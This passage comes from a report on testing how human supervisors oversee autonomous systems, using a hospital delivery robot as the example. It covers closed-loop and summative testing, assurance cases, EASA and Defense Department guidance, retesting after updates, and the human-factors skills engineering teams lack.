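4. Laboratory robots that imitate the spacecraft's motion
5. Flight

The controller has to meet set criteria before it moves to the next stage. In the first simulation, it only has to perform well enough to justify the cost of the next test.

Hobbs and colleagues insist on closed-loop tests, in which each decision affects what happens next. Traditional spacecraft tests often feed recorded data to the software, which shows that the code runs but not what effects its decisions would have.

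Recorded deliveries have the same weakness when used to test supervisors. If a supervisor overrides a robot's decision to wait, the next clip is the same as it would have been anyway. In a closed-loop simulation, the robot takes the detour, meets a cleaning crew in corridor B and asks for help again while two other robots are waiting. The supervisor's workload therefore depends partly on earlier choices. Recordings are still better for comparing two displays, because everyone judges the same cases.

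The spacecraft framework covers only how the software reasons and acts. Hobbs and colleagues leave "collaboration and interaction" to future work, so a controller could pass every stage without anyone checking whether its operators understand it. The delivery robot's team could avoid this by adding a user test to each stage. They could test messages on paper alongside the first simulation, run simulated shifts alongside the detailed one, and test real robots with real supervisors before the robots reach a ward.

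### What the Defense Department asks testers to cover

The Department of Defense distinguishes three relationships between a person and an autonomous system, each with its own focus for testing:

| Relationship | Example for the delivery robot | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop: a person approves or rejects the system's recommendations | The robot asks whether to enter a ward with an infection warning | Whether the screen lets the supervisor make an informed choice |
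| On the loop: a person monitors the system and steps in when necessary | The robot waits behind a trolley | Whether the robot detects problems and alerts the supervisor, and whether the supervisor responds well |
| Out of the loop: the system acts without a person | The robot loses its network connection | Whether the robot works reliably and stays within its instructions |

A system can move between all three during a single task, so testers must also test the transitions. They should include cases where a person is supposed to step in but doesn't. In a simulated shift, they could call the supervisor away from the desk just as a robot requests help, or restore a lost connection halfway through a detour and measure how long the supervisor takes to catch up.

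The guidebook groups its measures of teamwork under role clarity, situation awareness, and communication. Role clarity includes whether people know who has control and how to hand it over. The guidebook also calls for more than questionnaires, and for tests that account for stress, workload, and fatigue. It is more useful as a checklist than as a test plan, because its chapter on these measures sets no pass marks or participant numbers, and elsewhere it describes human-factors solutions for military autonomy as immature.

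The test interface that the guidebook recommends for injecting faults can also repeat a scenario, record people's responses and workload alongside the system's internal data, and train operators. If the robot's team used it for training, they would have to keep some scenarios out of the training, or the summative test would partly measure how well supervisors remembered them. The guidebook also warns that artificial events may not capture the complexity of the real world.

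### The summative test in a safety argument

A summative test checks whether the near-final product meets its requirements. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance for medical devices is a good model, even if the robot isn't legally a medical device. It recommends testing the final design with participants who represent the real users, under realistic conditions, on every critical task, meaning one where a mistake could cause serious harm. If the test reveals a serious problem, the team has to fix it and test again, so the first test has in effect been a very expensive formative test.

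The results can then support a safety argument. The Department of Defense recommends an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe and fit for its purpose. The team starts with a broad claim and divides it into smaller ones until it can support each with evidence. It also records "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false. For the claim that trained supervisors override the robot's mistaken waits in time, part of the argument might look like this:

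| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The message gives the robot's actual reason | Tests that change the stated cause | No test took place near the lifts |
| Supervisors understand the message | Comprehension questions | Only day staff took part |
| Supervisors override at least 90% of mistaken waits within ten seconds | A summative test in which they overrode 108 of 120 | Half the waits in the test were mistaken, so supervisors were unusually alert |
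| The results apply to the current software | A comparison of the robot's decisions before and after each update | Many small changes have added up |

The third claim is stronger than its evidence. As calculated earlier, a score of 108 out of 120 is compatible with a true rate as low as 78%. If mistaken waits would otherwise block a lift 20 times a year, two lifts a year would stay blocked at a 90% override rate and more than four at 78%. The team can plan for the worse figure, test more supervisors, or have the robot clear the doors without help.

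### Where EASA's rules stand

Aviation regulators are also starting to ask for evidence about the human role. In a September paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. People need a workable role, including training, alerts, and ways to override the system and recover from problems. EASA suggests asking applicants whether the role they expect of people is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. Applicants can begin to show this by measuring how often supervisors override the system in time, rather than just stating that supervisors can.

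EASA's first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, cover human factors alongside AI assurance and ethics. They apply to AI that assists people or works with them as a team. The human-factors part grew out of EASA's earlier guidance on explanations and human-AI teaming. According to Waller's November 2025 presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, the agency also moved over-reliance from the ethics objectives to the human-factors part. This seems sensible, because a developer can measure over-reliance in a user test and reduce it through design.

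The rules are still some way from taking effect. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. According to Unmanned Airspace, the second proposal, for particular areas of aviation, was due in 2026.

Even when final, these rules may not cover one person supervising several drones, because EASA has so far addressed that only in its draft guidance.

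### Monitoring the robot in use

The Department of Defense expects testing to continue after a system enters service, because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the most serious failures are very rare. It recommends logging, user feedback, and regular tests in realistic scenarios. The robot's team could track how often supervisors override each type of decision, how long they take, and how often ward staff push a robot aside.

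These figures can be hard to interpret. If overrides fall from 10% to 5%, the robot may have improved, or the supervisors may have stopped checking. The occasional planted errors suggested earlier can help the team tell which happened, because it knows how many the supervisors should have caught. Supervisors should also know what the hospital will do with the data. If they think it will use the log to discipline them, they may start making whichever choice is easiest to defend.

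### When an update makes old results out of date

An engineer who edits the waiting rule in a behaviour tree usually knows which decisions will change. But retraining a neural network on new pictures of beds may also change how it reacts to trolleys, even if the display looks the same.

Suppose supervisors have learned that the robot is often wrong near the lifts, where the floor is polished, and nearly always right in the ward corridors. They check the camera for every decision near the lifts, where they catch every mistake, and accept the rest without looking. An update then changes where the robot makes its mistakes:

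| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions in ward corridors (of 700) | 665 | 630 |
| Right decisions near the lifts (of 300) | 180 | 270 |
| Right decisions by the robot alone (of 1,000) | 845 | 900 |
| Good outcomes with supervisors | 965 | 930 |

The new version is more accurate, but supervisors get worse results with it because it makes more mistakes where they don't look. Their mental model, which was right about the old version, is now wrong. The summative test no longer applies either, even though the screen and the supervisors haven't changed.

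*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed in experiments that an update can make an AI more accurate and still harm the performance of the people who use it. The paper proposes training the new version with an extra penalty for mistakes the old version didn't make. For the robot, this might mean accepting a smaller improvement near the lifts to avoid new mistakes in the ward corridors.

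Systems that keep learning during use are even harder to test. The Department of Defense points out that test results for them describe the system only at the time of the test. Such a system may also forget its training for rare but important situations. For example, a robot that learned every night from ordinary deliveries might gradually get worse at handling surgical beds. The simplest solution is to turn off learning during use and release changes as numbered versions that the team can compare.

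### When to repeat a user test

A reasonable rule is to repeat a user test whenever an update changes something that the test's result depended on. To apply it, the team has to record the conditions of each test, including the software version, the display, the kinds of mistakes the robot made, the participants' training and the number of robots they supervised. Before each release, engineers can replay a fixed set of logged situations through the old and new software and look for these changes:

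| What has changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The wording, timing, layout or controls | A formative test, plus the summative test if the safety argument relies on that part of the display |
| Where the robot makes mistakes | The part of the summative test that covers those situations |
| What causes a particular message | The faithfulness tests, plus comprehension questions if the message now means something different |
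| The users, their workload or the building | The whole summative test |
| None of these | No user test, but keep monitoring |

For the second row, the team needs a limit on how many decisions can change from right to wrong before it repeats the test. It might set the limit at 1% of the decisions that supervisors usually accept without checking. In the example, at least 35 of 700 such decisions (5%) changed this way. The limit should be lower for mistakes that could block a surgical bed.

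The team should compare each release with the last version it tested with users, not just with the previous release. Otherwise, ten updates that each spoil 1% of decisions could together spoil 10% without triggering a test. Participants should include supervisors who have worked with the old version, because new recruits have no outdated expectations.

The FDA's guidance takes a similar approach to modified medical devices. The manufacturer analyses the risks of the change, including its indirect effects on how people use the device, and can limit any new test to the tasks the change affects.

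### Whether frequent releases make this unaffordable

A company that updates its robots every two weeks could object that it can't repeat user tests 26 times a year. The earlier comparison of three displays needs 81 supervisors for 50 minutes each. Running it for every release would take about 1,750 hours of supervisors' time a year, roughly a full-time job.

That comparison tests whether the explanation helps at all, so the company doesn't need to repeat it for every release. The smaller acceptance test takes twelve supervisors about two hours in total, or 52 hours a year if the company runs it every two weeks. But it could easily miss a fall in the override rate from 90% to 80%, so passing it would provide only limited reassurance.

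The Department of Defense recommends automated tests for every change, along with code isolation, which separates safety-critical software from the rest so that less important changes need less testing. Both reduce the work of testing the robot. They help less with human-factors tests, because supervisors' expectations depend on the behaviour of the whole system. In the example above, the update worsened supervisors' results without changing the display code.

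A more promising option is to release invisible fixes every two weeks and save changes that affect supervisors for a few larger releases a year. The team would then run four thorough user tests instead of 26 weak ones. It could also tell supervisors where the robot now makes more mistakes and test whether knowing this changes what they do. But hospitals would wait longer for improvements, and the team would still have to release urgent safety fixes immediately, with a warning, and test them with supervisors as soon as possible afterwards.

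The objection is therefore right about testing every release, but it doesn't justify keeping an old test result in the safety argument after the robot's behaviour changes. If the company can't afford to test whether supervisors still catch the robot's mistakes, it should change the robot's behaviour less often or stop relying on supervisors to catch them.

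## The skills teams need and the gaps in current practice

Someone on the delivery robot's team has to notice that an update has changed where the robot makes mistakes, and know that the old user test no longer applies. Someone also has to write the explanation requirements, check that the messages are true and watch supervisors use the display. In 2021, a group of UK experts tried to list the skills this work requires, and later studies of development teams show how often those skills are missing.

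### The 2021 workshop

The TAS Hub coordinated a UK research programme on trustworthy autonomous systems. On 14 September 2021 it held a three-hour workshop on skills, which Naiseh, Bentley and Ramchurn (2022) describe in *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS)*. Forty experts attended the first session, with talks on teaching from the NHS AI Lab, the technology company Thales and the Australian National University. Fourteen stayed for the second session. They split into three groups to discuss skills frameworks, university courses and industry training, and each group chose its top three priorities. The result was a draft skill set:

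| Type | Skills |
|---|---|
| Soft | Teamwork, communication, management |
| Strategic | Critical and creative thinking, solving problems, adapting to change, learning independently, managing one's own work, knowing the relevant law and regulation |
| Technical | Human factors, explainability design and testing, user experience, programming, machine learning, software engineering, hardware design, risk assessment, finding and reducing bias, making ethical decisions |

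The groups also made four recommendations:

- Make courses more interdisciplinary, for example through joint projects between departments.
- Provide what the courses need, such as lecturers with broad backgrounds, laboratories, simulation tools and internships.
- Increase diversity in the workforce, partly so that the systems work well for a wide range of users.
- Identify the skills that different roles need, including existing roles such as project manager and executive.

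The last recommendation fits poorly with the skill set, because the experts accepted every technical skill as necessary for every role. Taken literally, this means a hardware designer must be able to test explanations and a user-experience designer must be able to design hardware. The experts probably meant that everyone needs a basic understanding of each skill, since they also expected roles to need different levels of skill. Naiseh and colleagues leave open whether to teach the whole set to everyone.

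The evidence behind the list is thin, since it comes from fourteen people in one research community who had an hour for the main exercise. Naiseh and colleagues were concerned that 26 of the 40 experts left before that exercise, although concurrent sessions may have drawn some of them away. The workshop did not involve watching engineers at work or examining failed projects to see which skills were missing. The list is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't show that teams with these skills build better systems.

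### Turning two skills into observable abilities

"Explainability design and testing" on a CV tells a manager very little. It is more useful to list what a person should be able to do, with an exercise that would reveal whether they can. For the delivery robot, the two relevant skills might become eight abilities:

| Ability | Exercise | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Write a testable explanation requirement | Rewrite "The robot shall explain its detours" so that a colleague can test it without asking what it means | Every engineer |
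| Check faithfulness | The display reads "corridor blocked". Use the simulator to find out whether that is why the robot turned back | Every engineer |
| Spot a misleading trust score | A report says that trust rose from 4.8 to 5.6 out of 7 and supervisors accepted 95 of 100 decisions. Say what is missing | Every engineer |
| Watch a user without helping | Let a nurse try a new message for ten minutes, then write down what the nurse misunderstood | Every engineer |
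| Know when to call a specialist | Sort ten proposed changes into those the team can test itself and those it can't | Every engineer |
| Analyse a job | Work out how many robots one person can supervise on a night shift | Specialist |
| Design a comparison | Plan a test that could show whether a message helps, including the number of participants | Specialist |
| Judge a safety claim | Decide whether a summative test supports "supervisors override mistaken waits in time" | Specialist |

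"Every engineer" here means anyone whose work affects how the robot behaves near people or what it reports. The workshop did not produce a division, so this one is a suggestion.

A good answer to the faithfulness exercise is to change the battery level as well as remove the trolley. The trust exercise leaves out how often the robot was right. If it was right 80 times out of 100, supervisors accepted at most 80 right decisions, so at least 15 of the 95 they accepted were among the robot's 20 mistakes. Their trust rose even though they missed these mistakes.

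Knowing when to call a specialist is the hardest of these abilities to teach, because an engineer who doesn't see a problem has no reason to ask for help. A team can make it easier by agreeing on a few triggers:

- A mistake could injure someone or delay urgent care.
- A person has only seconds to respond.
- The result will go into the safety argument.
- Two measures disagree, for instance because supervisors prefer a display but miss more mistakes with it.
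- The users differ from those in earlier tests.

### Developers who misread explanations

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether people who build machine-learning models read explanations of those models correctly. They gave eleven people who worked with machine learning at a large technology company a model that predicted whether someone had a high income, and one of two popular tools for explaining it. Both tools drew charts of how much each input, such as age or education, contributed to the predictions.

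The exercise contained six common problems, most of which the researchers had planted in the data. For example, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so the model predicted unusually high incomes at that age. Four of the eleven participants noticed something odd. Another wrote of the spike at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and concluded that it made sense. Only one participant noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category.

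On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted. They rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available and widely used.

Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw explanations in which the names of the inputs had been rearranged so that the least important appeared the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. People with more experience were less easily misled.

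The study used a table of incomes, and the survey participants could not explore the data themselves. Reading a robot's decision trace is a different task and may be easier. But the maintenance engineer who uses a saliency map to explain eleven stops is in much the same position as these participants. The participants' high confidence is also a reason to test engineers with planted faults rather than ask them how well they understand a tool.

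### How rarely researchers test explanations with people

An engineer who looks for examples of good user tests in the research literature will have to search for them. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to search a large database of papers:

| Papers | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On explainable AI | 18,254 | 100% |
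| With a phrase such as "user evaluation" in the title or abstract | 253 | 1.4% |
| Of those, on topic | 237 | 1.3% |
| Of those, tested with people | 128 | 0.7% |

The true share is almost certainly higher than 0.7%. The search required a word such as "user" or "human" just before one such as "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". It did not include "study" as an option, so it would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only "a user study with 40 participants". The 18,254 papers also include some that use explanations for scientific discovery, where a test with users may be unnecessary.

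Suh and colleagues reply that even if their search was wrong by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would have tested their methods with people. However, they also cite two reviews that found much higher rates. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that one in five included a test with users, nearly thirty times the rate Suh and colleagues found. In the other review, eight of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning included one. These samples are much smaller, but the reviewers read the papers instead of relying on search terms. "Under 1%" is therefore a poor estimate of how often researchers test explanations with people, although most papers in all three reviews did not report such tests.

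Many of the tests that do exist are weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Suh and colleagues found that many evaluations simply asked people whether they thought a method was explainable, or compared its explanation with an obviously worse one.

In October 2026, *XALIGN* reported on a tool that displays AI explanations as charts, which three people had tried. All three strongly agreed that they would use it on other data, and all agreed that it would help them avoid trusting a model too much. But only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two were unsure. Three people can be enough for a formative test, but their ratings can't show that the tool prevents over-trust.

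### Human factors in agile teams

Companies could in principle do better than researchers, because they have products to test and customers to ask. For *Managing Human Factors in Automated Vehicle Development* (2024), Muhammad, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten people at Swedish automotive companies, including Volvo. Five were human-factors experts, four were engineers and one was both. Their companies used agile development, in which small teams make many of their own decisions and work in short cycles called sprints.

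Most interviewees said that human-factors expertise went mainly into the interface (the screens, sounds and controls). But how a vehicle moves also affects people. For example, a car's position in its lane can make passengers feel safe or uneasy. A patient with a drip stand will care more about how fast a delivery robot approaches than about its display.

Human-factors experts and the engineers who developed the automation seldom spoke directly. One expert said contact with developers happened "very rarely, unfortunately", and usually through a group leader. Another said the company had tried putting an interface expert in every team but did not have enough of them. Interface or user-experience designers did the human-factors work where there was no expert.

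Only a few interviewees described running user studies, and they did so only for new functions. Studies cost money and take time, which makes them hard to fit into a sprint. Companies also struggled to manage broad requirements, for example that the vehicle should not surprise other road users. The engineers at Daimler Truck had similar trouble turning a general aim into something testable.

The same researchers looked for solutions in a second set of interviews, reported in *Requirements Strategy for Managing Human Factors in Automated Vehicle Development* (Muhammad, Knauss and colleagues, 2024). They spoke to 13 people at 12 companies around the world, after contacting 39. Most thought it helped when someone clearly owned the human-factors requirements. One company had hired a product owner (the person who sets a team's priorities) who spent half their time on user experience, so the team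 now wrote those requirements itself.

Most interviewees were positive or neutral about the idea that key roles such as product owner need human-factors expertise, but two rejected it. One of them thought a separate group could not do this work alone, because everybody might have something to contribute. The interviewees also disagreed about traceability, which means linking each requirement to its source and tests. Some documented these links carefully, while others considered them useful for reports but not for development.

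These interviews are good evidence of the obstacles people encounter but weaker evidence of how to remove them. The researchers recruited the first group through their own contacts. Everyone in the second group had some knowledge of human factors, so that group may have been inclined to think the subject deserved more attention. Neither study measured whether companies with clearer ownership built better vehicles.

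### Training generalists or hiring specialists

The Institution of Mechanical Engineers, a UK professional body, held a roundtable of 20 experts on automation in transport. According to Sarfas's summary, *IMechE sets out challenges and opportunities of safe transport automation*, companies often assume that having a specialist takes care of human factors. The experts wanted engineers to take responsibility for human factors at every stage of design. There is a strong case for this, because many decisions that affect users don't look like human-factors decisions. For instance, the developer whose object detector discarded its confidence level may never have thought about the supervisor.

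The argument for using specialists is that a short course can't replace years of training. An engineer who has learned to run a simple user test may not notice that ten decisions by one supervisor are not ten independent results. A little training could even do harm if it makes engineers more confident without making them more accurate. University courses are already crowded, so adding human factors means removing something else. The roundtable therefore put most of the emphasis, at least for the next few years, on training working engineers.

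Specialists may also find it easier to insist on a test that delays a release. The UK technology trade association techUK suggests that companies create dedicated responsible-AI roles with clear mandates and a direct line to senior leaders. Its advice covers responsible AI in general, but it applies to human factors too, because a specialist who reports to the manager of a late project will find it harder to say that the supervisors' display has failed its test.

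According to the Department of Defense's testing guidebook, some of the department's testers have no experience of autonomy, and some experts in software and AI have no experience of military testing. Other staff have neither kind of experience but still need to use the results. The guidebook also says that organisations have not arranged people's roles efficiently, and warns that these gaps can lead teams to miss design problems and shift the risk of an untrustworthy system to its users.

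In one example, systems engineers without expertise in autonomy write requirements for a robot arm. They specify that the arm "shall not contact objects" and that it "shall grasp the tool", which conflict because the tool is an object. Listing the objects to avoid wouldn't fix this, because the list can't cover everything that might enter the workspace. A human-factors specialist who doesn't understand the robot's software could make similar mistakes, such as requiring an explanation that the software has no data to support. The IMechE roundtable likewise concluded that human-factors professionals need a solid understanding of the design process.

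The guidebook describes the personnel problem better than it solves it. The remedies it lists for this problem are engineering and testing methods, such as assurance cases and continuous testing, and include no training courses. It also excludes organisational roles and responsibilities from its scope.

The number of specialists limits the choice. Suppose the robot's manufacturer has 20 development teams and two human-factors specialists who each work 40 hours a week. Each team can have four hours of a specialist's time a week, or eight in a two-week sprint. That is enough to review a requirement and sit in on a prototype test, but not to plan and run a comparison of three displays. If the specialists spend that time correcting wording such as "+4 min", they will have none left for the summative test.

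It therefore makes sense to train engineers in the five abilities marked "every engineer" and leave job analysis, comparisons and safety claims to specialists. Each team should also have a named person responsible for its explanation requirements. The main weakness of this arrangement is that engineers have to recognise when they need help, and the participants in Kaur's study were confident while missing most of the problems. So the release process should set in advance which changes go to a specialist. A change affecting the lift doors, for example, would go to one even if the team saw nothing wrong with it.

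### Courses and their results

After the 2021 workshop, Naiseh and colleagues planned to turn the TAS programme's research into open teaching materials and study their effects. Several courses now cover parts of the skill set:

- The TAS Hub and the Australian National University developed a short online course for professionals who want an overview, according to the Robotics Australia Network's *ONLINE SHORT COURSE ON TRUSTED AUTONOMOUS SYSTEMS*.
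- The University of York's *Safe AI and Autonomous Systems Training* includes how to assure teams of people and AI. York says that its training has helped staff at organisations such as the NHS and the Department for Transport, but gives no measure of what they learned.
- A doctoral course on dependable robots covers methods for testing robots in the field in the University of Edinburgh's *D2AIR* version, and human-centred design in Heriot-Watt University's *F21ZL*.

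Two of the workshop's organisers, Bentley and Naiseh, later helped review UK training in responsible AI, a broader subject that includes ethics and governance. The review, *A UK perspective on responsible education for responsible AI* (Klyshbekova, Reyes Cruz and colleagues, 2026), found 211 courses, toolkits and other resources online in 2024 and assessed the content of 47. Many did not make clear what learners should be able to do afterwards. The materials relied heavily on text and concentrated on basic understanding rather than application.

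Klyshbekova and colleagues also found no earlier research on how to evaluate such resources, so they developed their own framework. Its criteria include whether a course addresses its audience's needs and what its provider's interests are. The framework can help someone choose a course, but it doesn't measure what people can do after using the teaching materials.

Technopolis' *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) evaluation* (2026) assesses the public fund that paid for the TAS programme. It includes eight in-depth case studies, on subjects such as clean air and space weather, but none on the TAS programme.

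Design tools for engineers have had slightly more direct testing. In the master's thesis *Design for Calibrated Trust for acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, Valentine (2020) developed a four-part toolkit to help development teams design for calibrated trust. Designers and engineers tried each part and found it easy to use, but nobody tested the whole toolkit, and ease of use doesn't show that it leads to a better vehicle.

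There is no evidence that training engineers in human factors improves products. The most direct test would randomly assign development teams to receive training or not, have each team build a display for the same robot, and count how many of the robot's mistakes supervisors catch. Each team would count as one observation because its members build one display together. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of one standard deviation, researchers would need about 16 teams in each group. Detecting half a standard deviation would take about 63 teams in each group, or 126 in total, which few companies could provide.

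A cheaper study could test the engineers themselves. They would look for planted faults, such as a requirement without a time limit, a message that gives the wrong cause and a trust report that leaves out missed mistakes. They would do this before a course and again six months after it. An untrained group would do the same exercises to check whether people improve through experience or practice alone. The study would show whether engineers had gained the skills and kept them, but not whether they used them at work. The interviews at automotive companies suggest that short sprints often leave no time to do so.
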